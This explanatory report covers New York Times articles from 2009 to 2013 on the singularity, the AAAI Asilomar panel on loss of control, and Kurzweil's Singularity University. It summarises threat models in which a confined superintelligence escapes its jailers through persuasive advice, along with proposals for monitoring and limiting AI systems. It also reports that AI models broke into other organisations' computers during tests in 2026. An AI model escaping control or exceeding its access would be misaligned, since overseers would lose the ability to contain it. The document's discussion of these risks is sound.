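# The New York Times on machine-intelligence risk and the singularity movement, 2009 to 2013

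## The people and ideas the Times introduced in 2009

Since the 1950s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have expected machines to eventually become more intelligent than people, and have disagreed about whether people would stay in charge. Between 2009 and 2013, The New York Times brought this idea to general readers, mainly in three articles. John Markoff, a technology reporter, wrote two of them in 2009: a general essay on the subject in May, and a front-page report in July on a private meeting of artificial-intelligence (AI) researchers at Asilomar in California. In 2010, Ashlee Vance wrote a long feature on the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Singularity University, a school Kurzweil co-founded.

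Markoff's *The Coming Superbrain* (2009) went online on 23 May and ran the next day on the front of the Times's Week in Review section. In about 1,200 words, Markoff introduced most of the people discussed in this report. He also combined three ideas that are easier to judge separately.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest of the three is the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, a British mathematician whom Stanley Kubrick later consulted on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, gave it that name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea back to a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good argued that if a machine far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people could. Those machines could design better ones still, and machines would soon far surpass human intelligence.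 Good thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The History of Information entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* cuts off the quotation just before that condition.

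Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularised the term "technological singularity" for a predicted point at which smarter-than-human machines make change too fast to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

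Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could safely confine it. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would get a year of thinking for every half-minute of theirs, and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also let it escape. This assumes that the machine wants to get out, which Vinge did not argue for separately. He thought strict rules built into a machine would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He expected competition to defeat a legal ban too.

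In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, when, in Markoff's summary, machine intelligence would pass human intelligence and take over inventing. He reached that date by extending Moore's law from chips to technology at large. The law is named for Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who described in 1965 how the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling with each new generation of the technology.

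These ideas support one another only in their mild forms, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a non-profit called the Singularity Institute, had complained two years earlier. Yudkowsky (2007) argued that anyone who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human machine to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts both Vinge and the strong version of Good. If Vinge is right, nobody can predict what a greater intelligence will do. If the intelligence explosion happens, progress no longer follows the old curve, because machines are doing the designing at machine speed. Yudkowsky called the usual mixture of these ideas "Singularity paste".

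Markoff's essay mixes up several of these ideas and their sources. He wrote that Vinge had named the concept of ultrasmart computers "The Singularity", but Vinge used the name for the moment of upheaval that such computers would bring. Markoff also wrote that Vinge argued that accelerating progress had brought the world to the edge of a great change, which makes Vinge sound like Kurzweil. In Vinge's paper, the cause is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and faster progress without it would yield only "a glut of technical riches". Markoff credited the idea of machines that design better machines to the "Singulatarians" (usually Singularitarians, people who expect the singularity and want to bring it about or shape it) and never mentioned Good. In his July article, excerpted by Commonweal, he correctly credited the intelligence explosion to Good and the singularity to Vinge.

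### What the Times had already printed

Regular readers of the paper could have known most of this. Katie Hafner's profile of Vinge, *A Scientist's Art* (2 August 2001), explained the singularity in one clear paragraph: machines overtake people, begin to upgrade themselves, "humans cease to be the primary players", and the future becomes unknowable. When Hafner asked how long the runaway would take, Vinge answered, "Maybe 36 hours." By then he expected the singularity slightly later than he once had, between 2020 and 2040. Janet Maslin reviewed Kurzweil's book for the paper and called it "startling in scope and bravado", a line Penguin Random House still quotes in *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*.

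The columnist John Tierney then wrote about both Kurzweil and Vinge in 2008. In *The future is now?* (2008), published on 3 June, he reported on Kurzweil's talk at the World Science Festival in New York. Kurzweil predicted that within ten years a drug would let people eat anything without gaining weight, and that machines would be as smart as people by the 2020s. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran doubted that anyone could copy the brain's circuitry, because evolution had put it together so haphazardly. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and Tierney wrote that he would put his own money on Kurzweil. The column mentioned no dangers. In his August column on Vinge, more darkly titled *Technology That Outthinks Us* (2008), Tierney wrote that post-human intelligence would be as unknowable to people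 as human civilisation is to a goldfish.

The Times had already covered the singularity by May 2009. Hafner and Tierney had each written about one man with a striking idea, whereas Markoff described a Silicon Valley dispute with several sides.

### Who was on which side

Two of the sides had organizations with almost the same name. Kurzweil and the optimists had Singularity University, which was about to open when Markoff wrote. Kurzweil founded it with Peter Diamandis, the space entrepreneur who chaired the X Prize Foundation, and others; Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil* lists Kurzweil as co-founder and chancellor. Salim Ismail, who had started a product team called Brickhouse at Yahoo, came in to run it. The school sold courses on fast-moving technologies. Markoff quoted its aim of preparing a "cadre of leaders" to address "humanity's grand challenges", which came from the school's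 own publicity. Diamandis used the same words in his launch announcement, HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009).

Google gave the school money and NASA was mainly its landlord, although Halbur (2009), in *Google and NASA Team Up to Save the World*, described the school as a joint project of the two. NASA (2009) announced a lease at its Ames Research Center in California and at first named the centre's director, Pete Worden, among the founders. The agency later added a clarification to the release, saying that Worden had hosted the founding conference and offered advice, but that neither he nor any other NASA employee had a role in the school's operation or a financial interest in it.

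The Singularity Institute was a separate and older organisation, and it treated advanced AI as a danger that engineers had to deal with in advance. Its new president, Michael Vassar, told supporters in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (16 February 2009) that he had left an online music-licensing firm to take over the management, and that they should now write to him instead of Tyler Emerson. Yudkowsky was a research fellow there. He worked on friendly AI, his name for the engineering problem of building advanced AI whose goals are good for people, and had published a long treatment of it in 2001.

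People kept confusing the two organisations for years. When Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the institute also agreed to give up its name, and MIRI (2013) gave "brand confusion" as the reason for becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil also seems to have belonged to both organisations. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia entry, lists him as one of the institute's directors. That is thin evidence, but if it is right, readers could understandably have taken the optimists and the worriers for a single movement, because they shared the word "singularity", a conference and a board member. The two groups disagreed about whether the singularity would turn out well without a great deal of work.

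The Times also introduced pessimists, who had little else in common. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people were more likely to destroy themselves with their technology than to build a utopia with the help of superintelligent machines. He told Markoff for the May article that he still thought so, and added: "I wasn't saying we would be supplanted by something." Joy feared a catastrophe that could happen without a machine takeover. Yet in July, as the Commonweal excerpt shows, Markoff named Joy as a scientist who found the vision of smarter-than-human machines "plausible and unnerving". Both statements may be true of Joy, but someone who read only the July article would get a simpler picture of his views than he had given Markoff for the May one.

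Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, told Markoff that whether to build artificial intellects, which he called "artilects", was becoming "the dominant political question of the century". He expected the dispute to end in global war, as the title of his book *The Artilect War* suggests. Markoff's essay then misleadingly introduced Yudkowsky as "concerned about the same potential outcome". De Garis predicted a war among humans over whether to build the machines, whereas Yudkowsky worried about what the machines themselves would be trying to do. They also disagreed about the remedy. De Garis later mocked the Singularity Institute in *H+ Magazine*, arguing that truly safe AI was impossible.

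Markoff's definition of friendly AI is also slightly off. He called it a discipline for ensuring that machines "remain our servants or equals rather than our masters", which defines it by the machines' rank instead of their goals. A machine that served us could still do great harm if its makers had specified its goals badly, and Yudkowsky thought much of the difficulty was in specifying them well.

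Academic AI researchers, the largest group, hardly figure in the essay, and most of them seem to have doubted the whole scenario. The best evidence comes from a panel convened by the field's main scientific society, which had met at Asilomar three months earlier. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop the AI systems they had built. The panelists were invited, so their views may not represent the whole profession, but Bart Selman recalled the same mood some years later. In his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, he noted that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck researchers as too alarmist.

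### From Skynet to "Life's not fair"

Markoff opened with *Terminator Salvation*, which had just been released. He introduced its villain, Skynet, a military computer system that becomes self-aware and decides to dispose of humanity, which it regards as an irritant, "perhaps a bit like athlete's foot". He then described a 1961 story by Arthur C. Clarke in which the telephone network becomes conscious and wrecks the world's financial, transport and military systems. This was an obvious way to introduce the subject to Sunday readers, but it tied the danger to a machine that becomes conscious and turns on people, which is a poor guide to Good's argument. His argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not it is conscious or hostile.

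Markoff raised the matter in 2009 because AI had become respectable again. NASA and Google were paying attention to it, he wrote, and new companies were building search engines, machines that listened and machines that walked. He said this was why people were again asking where the technology was heading. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, a machine intelligence well beyond the human level, and Markoff did not press the point. Commercial demand for better search engines gave little sign of whether a machine could soon do an AI researcher's job, which the intelligence explosion depends on.

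The middle of the essay covers Kurzweil and the people who found him absurd. Markoff called him "a one-man marketing machine for the concept of post-humanism" and described his hope that "uploading", moving the contents of a brain into a computer, would come within his lifetime and let him escape death. Some engineers in Silicon Valley regarded these ideas as a new religion. Markoff quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the Rapture of the nerds", which refers to the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. He also quoted Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who observed that people who predict utopia always predict it for just before their own deaths. The comparison to religion was already common. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the singularity "a new religion – and a particularly kooky one at that" in Kushner's magazine profile of Kurzweil, *When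 Humans & Machines Merge*. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 about people who read about the subject in a newspaper and came away with "geek religion".

The remark is fair about Kurzweil, and Kelly's version is a real argument: a man who badly wants to live forever has a reason to find early dates convincing. But it does not apply to the others. Joy expected a catastrophe and de Garis expected a war, rather than a heaven. Vinge wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing the singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty. Because Markoff had introduced the whole subject through Kurzweil, though, the ridicule was likely to extend to everyone involved in it.

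Markoff ended by telling readers that their generation was "perhaps unlikely to need to rush to the barricades". He based this on the field's record, and added the forecaster Paul Saffo's maxim, "never mistake a clear view for a short distance." When John McCarthy set up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1964, its researchers told their Pentagon backers that an intelligent machine would take about ten years. Twenty years later, a crop of AI start-ups collapsed in what people in the field call the AI winter.

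The missed deadlines were a sound reason to distrust anyone's dates for such a machine, but they left open what would happen once it arrived. Markoff could have added Good, whose deadline had passed nine years before. Vinge had anticipated the objection in 1993, when he mentioned that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years and gave his own range of dates so that others could hold him to it. Markoff quoted no researcher on why an intelligence explosion might not happen, or on why people might keep control if it did. The worst outcome mentioned in his last lines is that the Valley's enthusiasts may die a generation too early to see the singularity. The roboticist Gary Bradski says "Life's not fair" in sympathy with them.

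## The July 2009 front-page article and the Asilomar panel

Two months after his essay, Markoff turned to the academic researchers he had mostly left out of it. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) went online on 25 July and ran on the front page of the Times the next day. It covered the Asilomar panel, whose members had spent months considering how likely an intelligence explosion or a loss of human control was, a question the essay had passed over. Most of them thought both were unlikely, though the headline suggested otherwise.

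### How the panel came about

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He told Markoff that the field would have to make "some sort of statement or assessment" sooner or later, because technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were making themselves heard.

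The panel's brief was fairly open. Horvitz and Selman cited Good and Vinge and asked the members to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. They wanted a "review and response" to concerns about loss of control, and asked whether guidelines for research or policies constraining what autonomous systems do would help.

The panel had 25 members, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led a subgroup on the pace of progress, popular concerns and control. Milind Tambe led one on shorter-term challenges, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, most of the members met in private at Asilomar. The group photograph on Horvitz and Selman's page for the panel shows 19 of them and gives the meeting dates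 as 21–22 February, a weekend. Markoff gave the date as 25 February, probably by mistake.

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act morally, had attended the panel. They had just published a book on the subject, so they had an interest in saying so, but the membership list confirms it. The Singularity Institute had no one on the panel either. The members knew better than almost anyone what current systems could do, but few had worked on Good's argument.

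The panel first presented its work in public on 15 July, ten days before Markoff's article. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena, where Mitchell, Tambe, Waltz and three other members were to present highlights. Markoff interviewed some of the Asilomar participants.

### What Markoff reported

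The article begins with a robot that can open doors and plug itself in to recharge, unstoppable computer viruses, and Predator drones. People still controlled the drones remotely, but the article said they came "close to a machine that can kill autonomously". Willow Garage, a Silicon Valley company, built the robot, and the Times captioned its photograph "Servant now, master later?" Markoff then wrote that a group of computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, was debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control.

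None of these examples is evidence that machines may outsmart people. A robot that finds a socket has solved a hard robotics problem, but a toddler can do more. A virus survives by copying itself, which doesn't require intelligence, and the scientists told Markoff that the hardiest viruses and worms had reached only a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. The drones raise a serious question about who decides to kill, but its seriousness doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is.

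The article is much less alarming after its opening. Markoff wrote that the scientists agreed they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. In the sixth paragraph, he reported that they "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the Internet. They were more concerned about what criminals could do with a speech synthesiser that passed for human, or with software that mined personal information from smartphones. They also expected self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots to threaten jobs, and agreed that robots able to kill on their own were "either already here or will be soon".

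Horvitz is the main voice in the article and comes across as trying to calm things down. He compared the technologists' ideas to religion and the Rapture, much as MacLeod had in the May essay. He also said the panel wanted to steer research away from catastrophe, and Markoff mentioned high-security laboratories as one possible measure. The article ends with a system Horvitz had built to ask patients about their symptoms and respond with empathy. A physician told him it was a great idea and added, "I have no time for that."

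Mitchell said that he had gone into the meeting thinking Joy and Kurzweil "were far off in their predictions", and that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. His remarks don't show that he had come round to their view, since the only issue he singled out was the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, urged scientists to talk to the public early, before the two sides became as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. He offered no opinion on how dangerous AI was.

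### The article and the chairs' report

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August, so nobody could check the article against it when the article appeared. The two accounts are consistent on several matters. The chairs wrote that people, organisations and hostile governments might use AI malevolently. They described future malware that could learn about its victims over a long time and then act secretly, and they wanted research on defences to start before any evidence of such crimes emerged. The ethics subgroup had discussed machines that seem to care about people while feeling nothing, which is the issue raised by Horvitz's sympathetic medical system. It had also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly, unforeseen damage.

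The article differs in emphasis from the chairs' account. It gives prominence to jobs, but the chairs did not discuss employment. They mentioned the targeting of weapons only as a decision that machines might one day make or advise on, whereas Markoff wrote that the researchers agreed that robots able to do this nearly existed. He may well have got both points from his interviews, so they are not errors. He left out the shorter-term subgroup's less exciting proposals, such as machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control back to a person smoothly.

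Markoff's account of the panel's mood is harder to defend. "Alarmed" does not fit a group whose chairs reported "deep enthusiasm and optimism" and noted that AI scientists found their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was also sceptical of more than he reported. He wrote that the researchers doubted centralised superintelligence and one way it might arise, but the chairs' "overall skepticism" covered the intelligence explosion itself and any large-scale loss of control. Further down the page, Markoff explained the intelligence explosion and rightly reported that some scientists found it plausible and others welcomed it. He never told readers that the panel had examined the idea and mostly rejected it, though one sentence would have been enough. This seems to me the article's most serious fault.

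The headline has a similar problem. It attributes the fear of being outsmarted by machines to the scientists, but the panel had met largely to respond to that fear in other people. Reporters rarely write their own headlines, but Markoff's opening gives the same impression.

In Markoff's defence, the panel itself raised the subject of losing control. He wrote that its report would assess "the loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", which is almost word for word from the panel's terms of reference. Those terms also mentioned possible guidelines for research, so it was fair to describe part of the panel's job as a debate about limits. The AAAI does not seem to have held the article against him, since Horvitz and Selman's page for the panel still links to it. The chairs wrote their report after the article had run on the front page, and they may have stressed the reassuring parts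 because of it, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, wrote that the control subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to explain why they were comfortable, but the chairs did not give those reasons. The closest their report comes is its remark about disappointing progress, which bears on when a very capable machine might arrive but has little bearing on what would happen afterwards. Some panelists seem to have noticed this gap, because they asked for research to define an intelligence explosion properly and to estimate how likely its different forms were. The members also agreed that research into verifying how complex systems will behave would be valuable.

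The two accounts differ most openly over the 1975 meeting. Molecular biologists met at Asilomar that year after halting certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, and they drew up guidelines that allowed the work to resume. Markoff wrote that the AI researchers had chosen the site to evoke that meeting, and that theirs "could be pivotal to the future of the field". The chairs confirmed that they intended the symbolism, but said they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a moratorium, while AI was making gradual progress. Markoff left readers to assume that the two situations were alike.

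### How readers and panelists responded

Within the week, Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the panelists, complained in *The Singularity* (2009) that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story" about computers that get too smart. He also wrote that the panel included many reasonable people.

McAllester, one of the panelists, then told him something close to the science fiction, that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and could do so within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later would come an "AI chain reaction", in which each computer makes a better version of itself. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which the subgroup McAllester chaired had reviewed. The chairs' phrase "overall skepticism"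 presumably summarized the panel's views accurately, but it left out a sharp disagreement.

Fortnow was confident that there would never be a singularity. He thought that people reason in ways no computer can, and concluded, "We are more than Turing machines", referring to the standard mathematical model of a computer. Several of his commenters, including the mathematician Gil Kalai, asked him to state that more precisely. Another compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought no one could ever synthesise organic compounds. His complaint about the article's tone is reasonable either way, but he did not defend the claim about the mind on which his confidence rested.

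McAllester called the chain reaction an "incredibly dangerous scenario" in a newspaper article quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. He was more measured on his own blog, where he wrote that no one could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, that its early stages would be safe, and that researchers could use those stages to test approaches to friendly AI. At least one member of the panel did worry that machines might outsmart people, so the headline had some basis.

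Some readers had the opposite reaction to Fortnow's. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) took the article to mean that the panel had looked only at near-term issues, and did not find the meeting "terribly interesting". Two weeks later the blogger read the terms of reference, found them more ambitious than the article had implied, and wrote: "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed." The post also helps explain why Good appears in the July article but not in the May essay. In a comment that the blogger accepted as Markoff's, the writer said he got his history of the singularity from his interview with Horvitz.

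The chairs' report drew criticism too. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the panel's plan to reassure the public. He granted that people might keep control of intelligent machines, but asked which people would. He argued that machines that obeyed their owners could still cause mass unemployment, destroy privacy and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He added that if richer people could buy larger minds, nobody else would be able to catch up. The panel had considered misuse by criminals and hostile governments, but its interim report offered little on this broader problem of power.

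### The final report and the change of mood

Markoff wrote that the panel would issue a report later in 2009. It issued an interim report in August but apparently never published a final one. Horvitz and Selman still described the final report as not yet issued when they reprinted the interim report in a 2012 book, and in 2026 the AAAI's page for the panel lists only the interim report and the slides from Pasadena. By contrast, a later AAAI presidential panel, on the future of AI research, worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published a full report on 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

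The 2012 book printed two replies to the chairs. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought their report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might come fairly soon, named deep learning as a promising approach, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was milder than his 1993 paper would suggest. He agreed with the chairs that collaboration between people and machines was important, and considered it, along with continued discussion, the best way to assure a good outcome.

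Selman spoke on 4 January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico, in a session with Bostrom and Elon Musk, according to the programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency in 2009, but said that five years later "a good fraction of AI researchers" thought differently because progress seemed to be accelerating. The main reason he gave was that machines were beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed such input, and could now connect them to the world. Much of the improvement came from neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then. Many researchers had given up on them, and he admitted that the field had not predicted their success.

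These slides record only Selman's impression, and he presented them to an audience that had come to discuss the risks. But he had co-chaired the panel, and he was conceding that its members had been poor judges of their own field's pace. In 2009 the chairs had compared their panel with the 1975 meeting and said that AI was less urgent than genetic engineering, but Selman now said that AI was harder to contain. He said that biologists could make their experiments safer with physical barriers and ban some of them outright, whereas techniques such as face recognition were already in use, and self-driving cars needed the same autonomy as weapons. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, including separate AI modules to monitor them, but said that there was still no consensus on what to do.

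Another member, Thomas Dietterich, supplied some of the analysis the panel had asked for. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that an explosion would not happen by accident. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover new shortcuts for solving hard problems, use them to design better computers and algorithms, and then give those creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought that only the last step was dangerous, and that people could prevent an explosion by limiting what the new systems were allowed to use. He considered this easy, since engineers do it whenever they test a new device. His argument is more useful than a bare statement of scepticism because it gives critics specific claims to attack, most obviously the assumption that people will want to keep the limits on once the systems become valuable.

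### The One Hundred Year Study

To continue the panel's work, Horvitz proposed a programme at Stanford University that would run for a century, and the university accepted it in June 2014. Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that many of the panel's questions were too large to settle in a single study. A standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to assess AI and its effects. Four of its first seven members had served on the 2008–2009 panel, and another 2008–2009 panelist, Sheila McIlraith, chairs the committee today.

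Loss of control was one of the 18 topics Horvitz gave the study. He asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might come about and what research could make it less likely. But he still expected that delays in deploying useful AI would do more harm than the dangers some people had raised, and he worried that premature fear might shut down valuable research. The old panel's chairs had emphasised scepticism about loss of control, but Barbara Grosz, the committee's first chair, described "differences of opinion" among AI researchers when she presented the panel's findings in her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz, 2015). Given what McAllester had told Fortnow, her description is probably the better one. She also advised thought and care in dealing with the media.

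The panel's expectations about crime have held up well. In 2009 the chairs knew of no criminal use of AI of the kind they described. In 2026 security agencies reported a sharp rise in cyberattacks by people using AI, and the One Hundred Year Study's third report covered problems "from battlefield targeting to synthetic media", in the words of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The panel's view on loss of control is harder to judge, because it doubted only that this would happen on a large scale, and so far it has not. But several leading AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The panel's request for better ways to verify what complex systems will do now seems much more justified than its advice to tell the public not to worry.

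## Ray Kurzweil and Singularity University in the Times, 2010 to 2013

A year after the Asilomar article, the Times returned to the optimists with Vance's *Merely Human?* (2010), in full *Merely Human? That's So Yesterday*. The article went online on 12 June and ran the next day on the front of the Sunday business section. It describes a course for executives at Singularity University and includes a long profile of Kurzweil.

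### Nine days for $15,000

The article opens with a robot rolling around a NASA building. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin steered it from miles away, and its screen showed his face. Vance wrote that Brin had become "part man and part machine", though he conceded that the "BrinBot" was a crude videoconferencing system on wheels. By the sixth day, its whirring through the lectures was annoying people, and someone had taped paper ears to it.

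About 30 people, almost all of them men, had come for the nine-day, $15,000 course. They exercised at dawn, had classes until about nine at night and then philosophised over wine and popcorn. They test-drove electric sports cars, took a group genetic test and ate meals billed as "life extending". The school also ran a ten-week course for $25,000, which had drawn 1,200 applicants for 80 places that summer. Google had given the school more than $250,000, and some of the company's earliest employees had given $100,000 each.

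Vance found that most of the executives were less interested in living forever than in their next business venture or investment. Robin Tedder, a Scottish baron with a vineyard and a racing yacht, had paid because he didn't think the school was "some kind of hoax", and he valued it mainly for the networking. An insurance executive hoped that people would one day steer hurricanes away from cities. When Diamandis announced over lunch that he meant to live 700 years, the students chuckled and he had to tell them he was serious.

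Vance was less careful about the singularity itself. He wrote that nobody could predict life after it, and in the next sentence predicted that people would merge with machines and stop dying. Yudkowsky had complained about this combination three years earlier. Vance also wrote of a "techno-utopia of 2030 or so" and never gave Kurzweil's date of 2045. He did quote James Hughes, who ran a small institute on the ethics of new technology, as saying that many people thought Kurzweil had "hijacked the Singularity term".

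### The man with 150 pills

Vance portrays Kurzweil as a serious inventor with some very strange plans. At 17 Kurzweil appeared on television with a computer he had built that composed music. He later made electronic keyboards, voice-recognition software and machines that read printed text aloud to blind people, and earned millions from them. At 62 he was taking about 150 pills a day, getting regular intravenous treatments and selling his own line of supplements.

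Kurzweil's father, Fredric, died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 58. He had since filled a storage space with his father's letters, photographs and bills. Kurzweil expected a future computer to combine these with his own memories, and possibly with Fredric's DNA, in what Vance called "a partial resurrection". The article quotes nobody on whether this could work, or on whether the result would be Fredric or a good imitation of him.

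### Thirty doublings

Kurzweil's argument begins with arithmetic he often used in speeches. Thirty steps of one add up to 30, but thirty doublings multiply the starting amount by 2^30, or about a billion. He said that the computing power a dollar buys had grown by about that factor since he was a student. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he based the figure on a mobile phone being a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the computer he had shared at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, which together make a billionfold improvement.

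He also expected the next billionfold improvement to take only 25 years, whereas the first had taken about 40. A billionfold improvement is about 30 doublings, so the doubling time would fall from about 16 months to ten. Kurzweil was therefore forecasting that the exponential growth would itself speed up, which is a stronger claim than his example suggests.

Kurzweil also argued that medicine and energy will start improving at the pace of information technology once people can manipulate DNA well, arrange atoms and use computers that surpass the brain. Progress in this century would then be 1,000 times greater than in the last. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to things that keep doubling, and most of the dispute is about whether medicine will.

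One objection is that nothing doubles forever. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) quotes Ilkka Tuomi, who studied innovation at a research institute in Seville, as saying that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter". Kurzweil had a reasonable answer for computing. He told the museum that Moore's law described only the latest of five technologies to carry the trend, so growth could continue after one of them reached its limit, but he had no comparable record for medicine.

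### Huebner and Bainbridge

The main sceptic in Vance's article is Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's total by the world's population. The curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873. US patents per head peaked in 1916, though they rose again in the 1990s. He concluded that the world had reached about 85% of the technology that would ever be economically worthwhile.

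Huebner's data contain more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the population grew faster than the number of innovations. Innovation per person can therefore fall even as overall progress speeds up. Such slow growth in the total is much harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's thousandfold increase. Huebner's evidence does address Kurzweil's broad claim about technology, if his list measures technology properly.

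Kurzweil told Adler that it didn't, and called the list arbitrary. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports some evidence against him: a later researcher found that Huebner's numbers correlated strongly, at 0.865, with a list another author had compiled for a different purpose. But both lists could share a fault, because historians may need decades to recognise which inventions mattered, and that delay would make any recent period look barren. A list also counts trivial and momentous events equally, and Huebner's source has 37 entries for space shuttle missions. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology who sided with Kurzweil, suggested tracking particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and added that some had grown exponentially and some had not. That is a sensible way to settle the matter, but Drexler's caveat means that Kurzweil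 can't assume the trend in computing holds elsewhere.

Huebner's paper also lists artificial intelligence, the possibility Kurzweil cared about most, among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. If machines do the inventing, innovation per person is no longer the relevant measure. Huebner told Vance that he didn't believe AI of the kind singularitarians describe "will ever appear", but this was an opinion that his graphs don't support.

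William Bainbridge, who had spent two decades evaluating grant proposals at the National Science Foundation, made a shorter and better objection. "We are not seeing exponential results from the exponential gains in computing power," he told Vance. He accepted Kurzweil's chart but rejected the conclusion Kurzweil drew from it. If each doubling of computing power improves drug discovery by the same fixed amount, thirty doublings multiply computing power by Kurzweil's billion but bring only thirty such improvements in drug discovery.

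Bainbridge gave no figures in the article, but economists have since argued over a similar pattern. An essay published by the OECD illustrates it with crop yields, which grew linearly under a constant research effort, so their percentage growth rate fell. Some economists take this as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and others see steady progress. The objection would be much weaker if AI began to do the research, since the effort would then grow along with computing power. Kurzweil was counting on that, but the past growth of computing power could not show that it would happen.

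### A lifeboat for the rich

Andrew Orlowski, a British journalist, objected to the singularity on other grounds, telling Vance, "It is rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship." Vance reported that some believers themselves expected humanity to split into long-lived, highly intelligent "Haves" and unimproved "Have-Nots".

Orlowski's complaint is most serious if Kurzweil is right about the technology, because unequal access matters only if the technology works. One possible reply, based on Kurzweil's own figures, is that if prices keep halving, the poor will soon be able to afford what only the rich can buy today. That happened with mobile phones. The reply is less reassuring about intelligence, because people who buy it first could use it to secure their lead, as Hibbard also feared that year. Vance printed no answer from Kurzweil to the objection, and may not have put it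 to him. He did quote the investor Peter Thiel, who thought there was "no good future" without the singularity.

### "An enormous puff piece"

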